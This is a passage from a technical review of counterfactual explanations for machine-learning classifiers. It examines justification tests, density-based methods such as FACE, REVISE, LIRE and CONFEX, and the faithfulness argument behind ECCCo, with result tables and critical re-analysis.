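| Iris | 41% | 0.05% | 0.04 | 0.12% |
| Half-moons (artificial) | 37% | 7.01% | 17.1 | 19% |
| Boston housing, forest | 63% | 16.0% | 25.2 | 25% |
| Boston housing, support vector machine | 29% | 6.1% | 13.6 | 21% |
| Recidivism | 81% | 26.6% | 30.8 | 33% |

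The two scores differ so much because $S$ does not depend on the size of an unjustified region. A region that contains one sampled point in a thousand counts as much as one that fills half the ball. On the iris data, four in ten flowers have an unjustified region nearby, but these regions contain only about one in 800 of the relevant points. On the recidivism data, the regions are both common and large.

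$S$ also depends on how many points are sampled. If a pocket fills 0.12% of the other class's territory, a sample of 500 points from that class has a 45% chance of hitting it, and a sample of 5,000 is almost certain to. $R$ would stay at about 0.12% in both cases. Laugel and colleagues treat $S$ as the main score, and it is the right one for testing whether pockets exist, but it is a poor measure of how much of a neighbourhood they occupy.

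Laugel and colleagues concluded in *Unjustified Classification Regions and Counterfactual Explanations In Machine Learning* that the choice of learning algorithm makes a large difference. In the thesis, which covers the same work, the average $R$ over six datasets is about 0.2 for random forests and boosted trees, 0.15 for k-nearest neighbours, 0.08 for support vector machines and 0.06 for naive Bayes. On the German credit data, random forests and k-nearest neighbours had nearly the same share of applicants at risk, but the average $R$ was 0.44 for forests and 0.31 for k-nearest neighbours. With the support vector machine, three quarters of the applicants still had a pocket nearby, but $R$ was only 0.10. A single decision tree has no pockets, because each of its leaves contains a training example of the class it assigns, so the pockets in a forest come from combining the trees.

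Laugel also found that $R$ rose on the Boston data when deeper trees or narrower kernels let the classifiers fit the data more closely. In a small forest on the half-moons data, limiting the trees to a depth of 10 instead of 14 merged one pocket with a supported region, and $R$ for the case beside it fell from 0.13 to 0. But reducing overfitting does not reliably remove pockets. A 3-nearest-neighbour classifier trained on two measurements of iris flowers had an accuracy of 0.98 but still had some unconnected regions, which a 1-nearest-neighbour classifier never has.

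### Where explainers end up

A pocket near the factual is harmless if the explainer avoids it, so the second test, Vulnerability Evaluation, checks whether the counterfactuals that explainers return are justified. Laugel and colleagues ran it only on vulnerable cases, which they defined as those with $R_x$ of at least 25%. The procedure is nearly the same as in the first test, but the ball is centred on the counterfactual and extends to the nearest correctly classified example of the counterfactual's class. If the counterfactual and that example are in the same cluster, the counterfactual is justified. If not, the search moves outwards until it finds a connection or runs out of examples.

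Laugel and colleagues tested three explainers. HCLS moves towards the point with the highest confidence in the target class within a maximum distance. Growing Spheres, which they developed, samples ever wider layers around the factual until it meets another class. LORE generates points near the factual, fits a decision tree to the classes the black box assigns them, and looks for the fewest conditions that would have to change. It normally returns rules, so they modified it to return a point. The table shows the share of counterfactuals for vulnerable cases that were justified.

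| Dataset | Growing Spheres | HCLS | LORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 63% | 63% | 70% |
| Half-moons (artificial) | 67% | 83% | 83% |
| Boston housing, forest | 84% | 86% | 100% |
| Boston housing, support vector machine | 93% | 95% | 100% |
| Recidivism | 94% | 94% | 98% |

Between 63% and 100% of the counterfactuals were justified, even though these cases had the highest share of unjustified points nearby. At least a quarter of the relevant points near a vulnerable case are unjustified, so an explainer that picked one at random would return a justified counterfactual at most 75% of the time. All three explainers exceeded 75% on the Boston and recidivism data but fell below it on iris.

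Laugel and colleagues do not report how many cases met the 25% threshold, but their averages give an upper limit. If a share $p$ of the cases have an $R$ of at least 0.25, the average $R$ is at least $0.25p$, so $p$ is at most four times the average. The share is therefore at most 28% for the half-moons cases and at most 24% for the Boston cases with the support vector machine. For the Boston forest the limit is 63%, the share with any unjustified region nearby, and for recidivism it is 81%.

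For iris the ceiling is 0.2%. The test set held 45 of the dataset's 150 flowers, so not even one flower could have qualified. Yet the results include a row for iris, so one of the figures must be wrong. Perhaps the average of 0.05 is a proportion entered in a column of percentages. It would then mean 5%, with a standard deviation of 4 points, and iris would no longer be such an extreme case of frequent but tiny pockets. Even so, at most one or two of the 45 flowers could have reached 25%, which is far too few to compare three explainers.

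Laugel and colleagues call the risk "quite high" in their abstract. Their evidence is that 29% to 81% of cases have an unjustified region nearby, but the share of people who would receive an unjustified explanation could be much smaller on most of these datasets. With the support vector machine on the Boston data, at most 24% of cases were vulnerable, and Growing Spheres returned unjustified counterfactuals for 7% of those, or at most 1.7% of all cases. The same calculation gives at most 9% for half-moons and 10% for the Boston forest. The test left out cases with smaller pockets, which would add to these figures.

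*Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* gives one figure without this filter. Laugel and colleagues checked the counterfactuals for all the cases in a small iris problem and found that 17.8% were unconnected. They do not specify whether HCLS or Growing Spheres produced them, though both ended in the same small pocket in the example they illustrate. The classifier was a support vector machine with the parameter $C$ deliberately set to 50. They describe this as strong regularisation, meaning a strong preference for simple boundaries, and blame it for the pockets. But in scikit-learn, the software library whose default settings they use elsewhere in the paper, a high $C$ means weak regularisation, because it penalises training errors heavily and so lets the boundary bend around individual flowers. The pockets therefore probably came from too little regularisation, which agrees with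 the results for deeper trees and narrower kernels. Because the setting was chosen to produce pockets, the 17.8% figure does not estimate how common unconnected counterfactuals are in practice.

### Does a longer change help?

The thesis gives the figures for the claim that counterfactuals further from the factual are less often unjustified. They are the share of counterfactuals that were justified and the average distance, for vulnerable cases with a random forest.

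| Dataset | HCLS: justified / distance | Growing Spheres: justified / distance | LORE: justified / distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.83 / 0.45 | 0.67 / 0.48 | 0.83 / 1.19 |
| Boston housing | 0.86 / 1.99 | 0.84 / 0.84 | 1.00 / 1.58 |
| German credit | 0.65 / 1.78 | 0.59 / 0.82 | 1.00 / 1.57 |
| Online news | 0.46 / 1.81 | 0.30 / 1.68 | 0.77 / 1.74 |
| Recidivism | 0.91 / 0.89 | 0.70 / 0.70 | 0.98 / 1.23 |

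On average, Growing Spheres makes the shortest changes (0.90) and has the lowest share of justified counterfactuals (0.62), while LORE makes the longest changes (1.46) and has the highest share (0.91). Laugel interprets this as a trade-off between justification and closeness. On the online news data, 70% of the counterfactuals from Growing Spheres were unjustified, so the problem can be much worse than the earlier results suggested.

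However, the individual rows do not fit a simple trade-off between distance and justification. On the Boston, credit and news data, LORE made shorter changes than HCLS and had a higher justified share. On half-moons, HCLS did better than Growing Spheres on both measures. Distance may help, but the way an explainer searches seems to matter at least as much. LORE's decision tree is a simplified copy of the classifier, so it may smooth over small pockets that the other two methods can fall into. This is only a guess, because the experiment did not vary distance while holding the method fixed.

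The thesis's figures also need some caution. They match the earlier paper for half-moons and the Boston forest, but for Growing Spheres on the recidivism data the justified share is 0.70 in the thesis and 0.94 in the paper.

HCLS did poorly on the credit and news data even though it looks for points classified with high confidence. Laugel concludes that the classifier's confidence may be high in some unjustified regions too.

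### Problems with the requirement

A counterfactual can be connected to the training data and still be far from it, because the path can be of any length and a single correctly classified example justifies every point in its region. The linear rule from the last section has no pockets, yet its counterfactual for one applicant was more than four units from anyone who had repaid. The problem is worse with a support vector machine that approves everyone far from its data, because if one borrower who repaid lies in that outer region, his example justifies all of it, out to infinity. The physician could receive a justified counterfactual and still find no patient who resembles it. Laugel and colleagues recognised this problem and proposed a separate measure of distance to the training data, the proximity score, for use alongside the test for connection.

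The requirement catches some pockets that a check on distance or density might miss. In a random forest trained on the iris dataset, Laugel and colleagues found a small square inside another species' region. A point in that square could have many training flowers near it, all of a different species from the one the forest predicts there.

It is also doubtful that a path justifies extending trust from a real case to a counterfactual, as Laugel and colleagues need it to. They want to find real cases that the classifier puts in the same class "for similar reasons", but a path guarantees only the same class. In a forest of 100 trees, for example, trees 1 to 60 might approve a real borrower. Along the path, the trees could change their votes one at a time, with a majority always in favour, until trees 41 to 100 approve the counterfactual. Only 20 trees would then have approved both, so a user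 who trusted the counterfactual because she trusted the real borrower's approval would be relying on a largely different set of votes.

Adversarial examples raise a similar difficulty. Laugel and colleagues mention that their ongoing experiments suggest adversarial examples meet the definition of justification. If so, an image misclassified because of a little added noise can still connect to a correctly classified image of the class it was wrongly assigned. They reply that justification was never meant to detect adversarial examples. That is a fair defense of the definition, but anyone who wants to exclude counterfactuals that merely fool the classifier needs another test.

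An unjustified counterfactual need not be wrong. The classifier may have generalised correctly to a kind of borrower the lender has not yet encountered, and one new borrower who repaid could make a whole pocket justified. Local Risk Assessment compares the classifier's predictions with the location of the training examples. It does not test whether people in the pockets would repay, so it cannot show how many pockets are mistakes.

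The measurements also have problems, most of which get worse as the number of features grows. The value of $\varepsilon$ is the largest distance from any sampled point to its nearest neighbour, and in the thesis Laugel calculates it only among points of the target class and $a_0$. Every one of these points therefore has a neighbour within $\varepsilon$, so a pocket that contains only one sampled point can never form its own cluster. One stray point can also make $\varepsilon$ so large that everything counts as justified, which is one reason for repeating the procedure. Small samples also cause errors in the other direction. Laugel tried different sample sizes on four half-moons cases, two of which had no pocket, and found that $R$ varied widely in all four until the sample was large enough.

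How large is enough depends on the dimension. If $n$ points are spread uniformly over a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions, the typical distance between nearest neighbours is roughly

$$n^{-1/d}.$$

For 10,000 points, this spacing is 0.01 in two dimensions and 0.4 in ten. A chain in ten dimensions therefore takes steps of nearly half the ball's radius and can step over any band of the wrong class thinner than that. Reducing the spacing to 0.01 in ten dimensions would take $10^{20}$ points.

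Uniform sampling also puts few points near the center of the ball, where a search for the nearest counterfactual would be most likely to land in a pocket if one exists there. In ten dimensions, half of a ball's volume lies in the outer 7% of its radius, and only about 0.1% lies within half the radius, so about ten of 10,000 sampled points would fall in that inner part. $R$ therefore mostly describes the outer shell, which may be why explainers on the Boston and recidivism data did better than a random choice from the ball would have.

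These effects tend to hide pockets. But Laugel also keeps the number of sampled points constant as the layers get wider, to avoid running out of memory, and leaves $\varepsilon$ unchanged. The points become sparser, so a region that does reach a more distant training example can appear to be cut off. Because the method can both miss pockets and report false ones, it is hard to tell whether the published shares are too high or too low for data with many features. Laugel lists high dimension as a limit of the method.

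The datasets are also small and simple. All have fewer than 70 features, and Laugel removed all non-numerical features because a continuous path between unordered categories such as "tenant" and "homeowner" makes no sense. Many loan applications consist largely of such categories. One could define a path over the numerical features for each combination of categories, but many combinations would have no training example to connect to.

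### Putting the requirement to use

An explainer that has the training data can meet the requirement by returning $a_0$, the nearest correctly classified example of another class, but another justified point may lie much closer to the instance being explained. Laugel and colleagues conclude that using the training examples seems necessary for the time being, although a post-hoc explainer often lacks access to them.

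Laugel suggests that explainers could make justification a goal of the search instead of checking it afterwards, and that developers could design learning algorithms that create no unjustified regions. He warns that his tests are currently too slow and too random to be used in such a search. Checking one counterfactual means sampling and clustering thousands of points, possibly several times, and the computation needed for clustering can grow with the square of the number of points.

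For decision forests, Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada's search avoids the sampling by considering only cells that contain training examples. Each cell is a box with a single class, so a straight line inside it connects the counterfactual to any training example there. If that example is correctly classified, the counterfactual is justified, with no $\varepsilon$ to choose. The restriction is stricter than justification requires, because it also excludes empty cells that connect to a supported region through their neighbours. But it guarantees that the counterfactual shares a cell with a training example, which a connecting path alone does not.

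## The view that counterfactuals should be kept in dense regions

A connecting path can be of any length, so a justified counterfactual can still resemble nobody in the data. Other researchers instead let the search end only where real examples of the target class are common, so that it never reaches an artifact in a gap.

In *FACE*, Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019) argue for this view in the interest of the person who follows the advice. Classifiers tend to be less reliable where data are sparse, especially near a decision boundary. A loan applicant who follows a counterfactual into such a region may get the loan and then default on it. Poyiadzi and colleagues compare four counterfactuals for one person. A is the nearest and B lies well past the boundary, but both have very little data around them. C and D lie in dense regions. C is closer, but they prefer D because only D can be reached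 by a path that stays within dense data, which they take as a sign that someone could actually make the change.

### The proximity score

For a counterfactual $e$, the proximity score of Laugel and colleagues is

$$P(e)=\frac{d(e,a_0)}{\min_{a\neq a_0} d(a_0,a)}.$$

Here $a_0$ is the nearest correctly classified training example of the class of $e$, and $a$ stands for each of the others. In the iris example, the counterfactual from Growing Spheres scored 0.82 and the one from HCLS scored 12.98. When Laugel and colleagues ran HCLS on the whole test set, 86.7% of the scores were between 0 and 3, but some were around 14.

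They equate the score with the Local Outlier Factor for $k=1$. This factor, a standard tool for detecting outliers, compares the density around a point with the density around its $k$ nearest neighbours. The two measures are almost identical, but the factor's formula sets the distance from a point to its neighbour to at least that neighbour's distance to its own nearest neighbour. For $k=1$, the factor therefore equals $\max\{1,P(e)\}$, so the 0.82 becomes 1 and the 12.98 is unchanged.

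With a single neighbour, the score depends heavily on which example happens to be nearest. Suppose a counterfactual lies 2 units from the nearest borrower who repaid. If that borrower's own nearest neighbour is 0.1 units away, the score is 20. If it is 4 units away, the score is 0.5, even though the counterfactual lies in almost empty space. A larger $k$ reduces this dependence on a single example.

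The score evaluates a counterfactual after the search has ended. *ACE* (Guerrero and Rojas, 2025) builds the Local Outlier Factor into the search by giving every outlier an infinite penalty. Four other approaches account for density in different ways.

### Paths through dense data

FACE, the method of Poyiadzi and colleagues, makes travel through sparse regions expensive. A path $\gamma$ through the feature space costs

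$$\int f\bigl(p(\gamma(t))\bigr)\,\lvert\gamma'(t)\rvert\,dt,\qquad f(p)=-\log p,$$

where $p$ is the density of the data, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A direct jump of length 4 through a density of 0.01 costs about 18.4, while a detour of length 10 through a density of 0.5 costs only 6.9. The method approximates the cheapest path in four steps:

1. Treat every training example as a node and link any two that are less than $\varepsilon$ apart. The cost of a link is its length times $-\log$ of the estimated density at its midpoint.
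2. Remove links that stand for impossible changes, such as getting younger, or for changes the applicant refuses to make, such as a divorce.
3. Mark as possible targets all examples where the classifier's confidence in the target class and the estimated density both exceed chosen thresholds.
4. Run Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm from the factual and return the target that is cheapest to reach.

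FACE therefore always returns an existing record, along with intermediate records that could serve as steps toward it. The links between these records are less secure, because the midpoint of a link can be in a dense region even when the stretches on either side are empty. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) describes the cost as an integral along the whole line between two examples. *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) offers a strict variant that allows a link only if the density stays above a threshold along its whole length.

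Poyiadzi and colleagues tested FACE on an artificial two-dimensional dataset and on images of handwritten digits, where it turned a zero into an eight through a series of intermediate zeros. These tests illustrate the method but don't measure how often it succeeds. On the artificial data, FACE returned no counterfactual under the strictest settings, a good one under looser settings and a bad one under still looser settings. Poyiadzi and colleagues expect users to start with strict settings and relax them until a counterfactual appears, so the protection against bad counterfactuals depends on the last setting tried.

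The graph also takes a lot of memory. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) reports that a common implementation needs memory proportional to the square of the number of examples, so its experiments used only a sample of the data. For a million past loans, the table of links would have $10^{12}$ entries. Sampling solves this but thins out the data, which can break paths that exist in the full records.

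### Search inside a generative model

A variational autoencoder consists of two neural networks trained together. The encoder compresses an example into a short list of numbers, its code, and the decoder rebuilds the example from the code. If training succeeds, the decoder's outputs resemble real examples, so a search for a counterfactual can change the code instead of the features.

Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, do this with a method called REVISE. They want the nearest $x$ in the target class with $p(x)>\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is a minimum density. Because they cannot compute $p(x)$ directly, they let the decoder $G$ stand in for it and minimise

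$$\ell\bigl(f(G(z)),1\bigr)+\lambda\,c\bigl(x^*,G(z)\bigr)$$

over codes $z$. The first term penalises missing the target class and the second penalises distance from the factual $x^*$. REVISE encodes the factual, then changes the code in small steps along the gradient until the decoded example changes class. The gradient has to pass through the classifier, which rules out random forests.

C-CHVAE, the method in *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* (2019), needs only predictions from the classifier. It slightly perturbs an applicant's latent code, decodes the result and submits it to the classifier. It doesn't need a measure of distance between applicants, which is useful when features mix incomes with job types. But a small change in the code may not be a small change for the applicant.

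REVISE's search stays near the data manifold but can still end in a gap along it. This can happen with the lender whose past applicants all had savings equal to a year's income. An ideal autoencoder would describe each of these applicants with one number $t$, which it decodes as an income of $t$ and savings of $t$. Under the rule that approves when three times income minus twice savings exceeds 6, the nearest approval for the applicant at (4, 4) was about (4.46, 3.69), which amounted to odd advice to earn more and save less. A search over $t$ would avoid that advice by taking her to just past (6, 6), but nobody in the records has an income between 5 and 7. The decoder produces points in this gap between defaulters and repayers as readily as it reproduces real applicants, and the quantity REVISE minimises has no term for how common a code is.

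Joshi and colleagues tried REVISE on records of credit-card clients. For one client who a neural network predicted would default, the advice combined a latest bill of 2,060 with a highest bill over six months of 1,549, which they acknowledge is a contradiction. An earlier method for linear classifiers also gave contradictory advice, recommending a latest payment of 6,010 while leaving her highest payment over six months at 110.

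### Forest cells that hold data

For decision forests, restricting counterfactuals to cells that contain real records gives a density estimate with almost no extra computation. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada describe it as a density that is constant within each occupied cell and zero everywhere else. The forest's splits set the cell sizes, so nobody has to choose a bandwidth. Their program, LIRE, passes every record through the forest once and stores the limits of the cell it lands in. To explain a decision, it finds the point nearest the factual in each occupied cell of the target class and keeps the closest one.

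In the three-tree forest, the search no longer includes the pocket, so the applicant at (7, 2) is told to raise her savings above 6 instead of cutting them.

LIRE took about 0.2 seconds on the forest trained on 55,000 digits, where the exact solver exceeded its 500-second limit. Returning the nearest record would be even faster, but on most datasets that record was 1.1 to 1.4 times as far away as LIRE's answer. With the same number of trees, it was 11 times as far away on a dataset with 2,400 features.

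But the density estimate is crude. A cell with one eccentric borrower counts as dense, even if the cells around it are empty. LIRE also returns the point in the cell that is closest to the factual, which may be far from that borrower if the cell is large.

### Limits on uncertainty

Bilkhoo, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *CONFEX*, limit the classifier's uncertainty instead of estimating density. They use conformal prediction, which turns a classifier's single answer into a set of possible answers. The developers set aside calibration examples with known outcomes and give each the score

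$$s(x,y)=\log\frac{\max_{y'\neq y}p_{y'}(x)}{p_y(x)},$$

where $p_y(x)$ is the classifier's confidence in the true class $y$. The score is negative if the classifier got the example right and positive if it got it wrong. They then choose a threshold $q$ that at least a share $1-\alpha$ of the scores do not exceed. For a new case, the prediction set contains every class whose score is at most $q$. If the new case is exchangeable with the calibration examples (roughly, if it comes from the same population), this set contains the true class with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$.

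Bilkhoo and colleagues show that returning the nearest point whose prediction set contains only the target class can make counterfactuals less plausible. The search chooses its points rather than drawing them from the population, and ReLU networks become confident far from their data, so the search can obtain a one-class set by moving away from the data. Bilkhoo and colleagues tested a small network on a large credit dataset and scored plausibility with a Local Outlier Factor computed on the target class with 20 neighbours, counting each counterfactual as $+1$ (an inlier) or $-1$ (an outlier). Their averages imply that 97% of the nearest counterfactuals were inliers when there was no limit on uncertainty. As they demanded more certainty, the share fell to 88% at $\alpha=0.05$, 11% at 0.025 and 2% at 0.01.

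With continuous features and finite data, no method can make the guarantee hold at every point separately without assumptions about the distribution, so Bilkhoo and colleagues settle for a guarantee within small regions. Their main method, CONFEX-Tree, splits the feature space into boxes until the calibration examples in each box differ by less than a bandwidth $h$ in every feature, and gives each box its own threshold. A point more than $h/2$ from the middle of its box in any feature gets an infinite threshold, so its prediction set contains every class and the search cannot return it.

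Sparse boxes should also drop out, because the standard formula for $q$ adds an imaginary calibration example with an infinite score. This makes the threshold infinite unless a box holds at least $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ examples, which is 9 for $\alpha=0.1$ and 99 for $\alpha=0.01$.

For every box $\mathcal X_g$, the guarantee is

$$\Pr\bigl(y\in C(x)\mid x\in\mathcal X_g\bigr)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha,$$

where $C(x)$ is the prediction set. It assumes nothing about the classifier or the shape of the distribution. It does require calibration data that played no part in training, and new people in each box who are exchangeable with the calibration examples there.

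The guarantee applies to everyone in the box as a group, but the search picks only points whose sets contain a single class. Suppose 100 people fall into a box and $\alpha$ is 0.1. Ninety get the set {approve, refuse}, which always contains the true outcome. The other ten get {approve}, and all ten default. The sets contain the true outcome for 90 of the 100 people, which meets the guarantee, but following the advice would make applicants resemble the ten who defaulted.

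For each factual, Bilkhoo and colleagues picked the nearest real test case whose set contained only the target class, then checked that case's true class. The table shows the results for California housing data with $\alpha=0.1$, so the correct share should be at least 90%. The last two columns describe the counterfactuals the method generated for the network. Bandwidths are multiples of the median distance between data points.

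| Bandwidth | Truly in target class, network | Truly in target class, forest | Average distance | Inliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100% | 100% | 0.21 | 86% |
| 0.10 | 94% | 95% | 0.12 | 83% |
| 0.15 | 84% | 82% | 0.09 | 81% |
| 0.20 | 69% | 57% | 0.07 | 78% |
| 0.30 | 75% | 51% | 0.06 | 73% |
| 0.45 | 73% | 45% | 0.04 | 71% |
| One threshold for all | 71% | 53% | 0.03 | 68% |

Only the two smallest bandwidths met the target. With a forest and a bandwidth of 0.45, fewer than half of the chosen cases truly belonged to the class given by the set. So the method can work well, but only with a suitable bandwidth, which developers have to find by testing. The test also uses only real cases, because nobody knows the true class of an invented point.

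CONFEX-Tree had the highest plausibility of the methods in the paper's main results, though Bilkhoo and colleagues reported it at the bandwidth where it did best. At the very strict settings of $\alpha=0.01$ and the smallest bandwidth, every counterfactual for the housing network was an outlier. Bilkhoo and colleagues suspect the method settled on outlying calibration points. But a box with only a few outliers should have had an infinite threshold at that $\alpha$, so either the program omits the standard correction or something else went wrong.

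### Dense with whom?

All these methods can fail if they measure density over everyone. The overall density is a mixture,

$$p(x)=\pi_+\,p(x\mid y^+)+\pi_-\,p(x\mid y^-),$$

where $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$ are the shares of people in the target class and the original class. Suppose 20% of past borrowers repaid, and at some point the density of defaulters is 1 and that of repayers 0.001. The overall density there is about 0.8, nearly all of it from defaulters. A pocket of approvals at that point would pass a test for density, although only one person in 4,000 there repaid.

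REVISE uses the overall density $p(x)$, and Guerrero and Rojas compute their outlier penalty on all the data. FACE considers only examples that the classifier confidently approves, but it does not check their true outcomes, so it could return a defaulter whom the classifier wrongly approved and who is surrounded by other defaulters. LIRE has a similar weakness because it also counts cells that hold only validation or test records, which the forest may have misclassified.

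Local thresholds do not ensure that a counterfactual is tied to similar people whom the classifier correctly places in the target class, although Bilkhoo and colleagues believe they do. A box might contain 100 defaulters, all correctly refused with log-ratios between 2 and 6 in favour of refusal. Their scores lie between −6 and −2, so the threshold might be −2.4. If the box has a small pocket where the network's log-ratio is 3 in favour of approval, the score there is −3 for approval and 3 for refusal. Only approval falls below the threshold, so the search may return a counterfactual in the pocket even though nobody in the box repaid.

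The remedy is to estimate density from correctly classified examples of the target class alone, as the proximity score does. FACE and LIRE could exclude approved borrowers who defaulted. REVISE could train its autoencoder on the target class, and CONFEX-Tree could accept only boxes with enough calibration examples of that class.

Even a high density of the target class is not enough if the other class is denser still. If 1,000 people like the counterfactual repaid and 9,000 defaulted, an applicant who reached it would resemble many repayers but still be a bad risk. Amoukou and Brunel (2022), in *Rethinking Counterfactual Explanations as Local and Regional Counterfactual Policies*, come closer to combining the two requirements. They return a range of values, such as 35 to 50 working hours a week and a salary of 40,000 to 50,000. Within that range, a chosen share of people who match the applicant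 on her other features must get the desired decision, and the range must include as many such people as possible. An empty region adds nothing to either count. Amoukou and Brunel also allow the method to use recorded outcomes instead of the classifier's decisions, in which case a range crowded with defaulters would fail the first condition.

### Errors, costs and people left out

The most obvious objection is that a density model has gaps too. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada call density estimation very hard in high dimensions, and an autoencoder trained on the same examples as the classifier has no more information about the empty regions than the classifier does. *Clarity* (2022) found that REVISE produced better and less noisy images than searches over pixels, but some were still unrealistic. Defenders can reply that an artifact can appear in a counterfactual only if both models err at the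 same point. That makes failures rarer, but a search for the nearest point that satisfies both models will still find their shared errors if these are close enough to the original input.

Explicit rules can catch some of these errors. In *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints*, Bobek, Bałec and Nalepa (2026) object that methods based purely on density leave experts no way to add what they know. Their method penalises counterfactuals that violate dependencies between features, which experts can specify or the method can learn from data. A rule that the highest bill cannot be lower than the latest one would have prevented the contradiction in REVISE's advice. But somebody has to think of the rule, and a counterfactual that satisfies it can still be far from any example of the target class.

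Counterfactuals in dense regions also require larger changes. For the housing network at $\alpha=0.1$, CONFEX-Tree with its most plausible bandwidth raised the share of inliers from 69% to 86%, but its counterfactuals were ten times as far away as the nearest ones (0.21 against 0.02). At $\alpha=0.05$ with the same bandwidth, 90% were inliers, but the distance rose to 0.53. LIRE's counterfactuals are also farther away than the exact solver's. Poyiadzi and colleagues would answer that distance is a poor measure of effort. An unskilled applicant may find it easier to raise her salary by training first than to double it directly, although the direct change is shorter. The longer change may also be worth making if it still works after the lender retrains the model. Still, an applicant who needs the loan now may prefer the smallest change that today's classifier accepts, and a method that excludes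 this change keeps her from learning about it and conceals a fault in the model.

Requiring counterfactuals to lie in dense regions is hardest on people unlike the majority. *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* warns that a small $\varepsilon$ in a graph like FACE's excludes people in sparse regions, including any underrepresented population. A fixed density threshold does the same. If a group makes up 2% of applicants and is spread as widely as the other 98%, its density is 49 times lower, so a threshold that suits the majority can exclude the whole group. On the small German credit dataset, CONFEX-Tree found no counterfactuals for anyone when $\alpha$ was 0.05 and the bandwidth was 0.15 or less. Relaxing the settings until a counterfactual appears would give the least reliable advice to the people with the fewest similar cases in the data.

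A relative density measure treats sparse groups more fairly. The Local Outlier Factor compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours, so a member of an evenly sparse group scores about 1, like a member of the majority. But if the lender has never granted a loan to anyone like the applicant, its data contain no example of such a person repaying one, and no threshold will produce a supported counterfactual. The lender could then tell her that its records contain no comparable successful borrower, which would not advise her on what to change but would give her grounds to contest the decision.

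## The view that the nearest counterfactual truly reports what the model does

The three-tree forest approves high earners with almost no savings, and the lender would surely want to know that. The nearest counterfactual for the applicant at (7, 2) reveals it, because the change it specifies is to cut her savings below 1. A search confined to dense regions would instead produce the advice to raise her savings above 6, and anyone who read this would reasonably conclude that higher savings improve an applicant's chances.

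### The case for reporting an artifact

If someone with an income of £70,000 and savings of £9,000 applied, the forest really would approve the loan. An auditor establishing what the deployed system does cannot leave out the inputs on which it behaves strangely, and a developer looking for bugs wants to see those first. Explanations that avoid gaps in the training data steer both away from the inputs where errors are most likely.

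Plausible counterfactuals can also make a bad model look sound. Altmeyer warns in *ECCCos from the Black Box* that people who look only for plausible counterfactuals may come to believe that even a highly vulnerable model has learned a plausible representation of the data. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) repeats a similar warning from Lipton (2018) that developers can tune explanations of any kind to satisfy people and so obscure a flawed decision process.

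Freiesleben gives a reason for requiring the nearest counterfactual rather than any near one. He imagines two approved points close to a refused applicant. They are identical except that the slightly more distant one also changes her gender from female to male. The model ignores gender, but an applicant who received the more distant point would think that her gender had counted against her. The nearest point cannot include a useless change like this, because undoing it would give an approved point that is nearer still.

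A counterfactual that has to resemble past borrowers can include a change that approval doesn't require. Suppose the lender whose past applicants all had savings equal to a year's income approves anyone with an income above £60,000. For an applicant with an income of £40,000 and savings of £40,000, the nearest approval is at an income just above £60,000, with her savings unchanged. A method that requires similarity to past borrowers would recommend raising both to about £70,000, so she would save an extra £30,000 even though savings don't affect the decision.

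### Why matching the model's output settles nothing

Altmeyer and colleagues share the auditor's concern, but they don't think an explanation is faithful just because it agrees with the model's output, which researchers call fidelity. Some popular explainers, such as LIME and SHAP, approximate the classifier around a case with a simpler model, which may get some predictions wrong. A counterfactual search uses the classifier itself, so every valid counterfactual has full fidelity, whether it lies among real borrowers or in a pocket. Fidelity therefore can't help anyone choose between the two.

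They illustrate this with handwritten digits. They trained a simple neural network that classified over 90% of test images correctly, without taking any steps to make it robust, and used three methods to turn a nine into a seven:

- A plain search in the style of Wachter and colleagues, which penalises only distance, produced an image almost indistinguishable from the original nine.
- A method by Schut and colleagues changes the most influential pixels to make the network confident, with no penalty on distance. Its image looked like an adversarial example.
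- REVISE, which searches through the codes of an autoencoder, produced an image that looked much more like a seven.

The network gave all three images a very high probability of being a seven. Most people would prefer the third, but the autoencoder had learned separately what digits look like, so the image may reflect the autoencoder more than the network. Freiesleben also warns against surrogate models, but he means models that replace the classifier and may assign different classes from it. REVISE consults the real classifier, and its seven correctly shows how the classifier labels one point. Altmeyer and colleagues are concerned because a second model helped to choose that point.

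They therefore set a definition of faithfulness beside the one of plausibility:

$$\text{plausible: } x'\sim p(x\mid y^+),\qquad\qquad \text{faithful: } x'\sim p_\theta(x\mid y^+).$$

Faithfulness is defined using the inputs that the classifier, with its fitted weights $\theta$, associates with the target class, rather than the true distribution of that class. The two definitions agree if the classifier has learned the true distribution. Otherwise, Altmeyer and colleagues accept a counterfactual that looks wrong.

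Taken literally, neither definition can rule out a point where the density is above zero, because a draw could land there. In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer and colleagues restate both as conditions that hold with a probability close to 1. In practice, a point can meet either definition to a greater or lesser degree.

### How ECCCo works

Their method, ECCCo (short for energy-constrained conformal counterfactuals), needs no second model of the data. It starts from the scores that a neural network computes for each class before turning them into probabilities. The energy of an input is minus its score for the target class,

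$$E_\theta(x\mid y^+)=-f_{y^+}(x),$$

and energy-based models, a family of generative models, turn energies into densities by

$$p_\theta(x\mid y^+)=\frac{e^{-E_\theta(x\mid y^+)}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the total equal 1. An input that scores 3 for approval has an energy of −3 and is about 2.7 times as dense as one that scores 2. Read in this way, any such classifier contains a rough picture of what each class looks like.

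ECCCo then searches for the point that minimises

$$L\bigl(x',y^+\bigr)+\lambda_1\,d(x,x')+\lambda_2\,E_\theta(x'\mid y^+)+\lambda_3\,\Omega(x').$$

$L$ penalises missing the target class, and $d$ penalises distance from the factual input. The energy term moves the counterfactual towards inputs that the classifier associates strongly with the target class.

The last term penalises uncertainty. It uses conformal prediction, as CONFEX does, but with one threshold for the whole feature space, and it is

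$$\Omega(x')=\max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_y C_y(x')-\kappa\Bigr).$$

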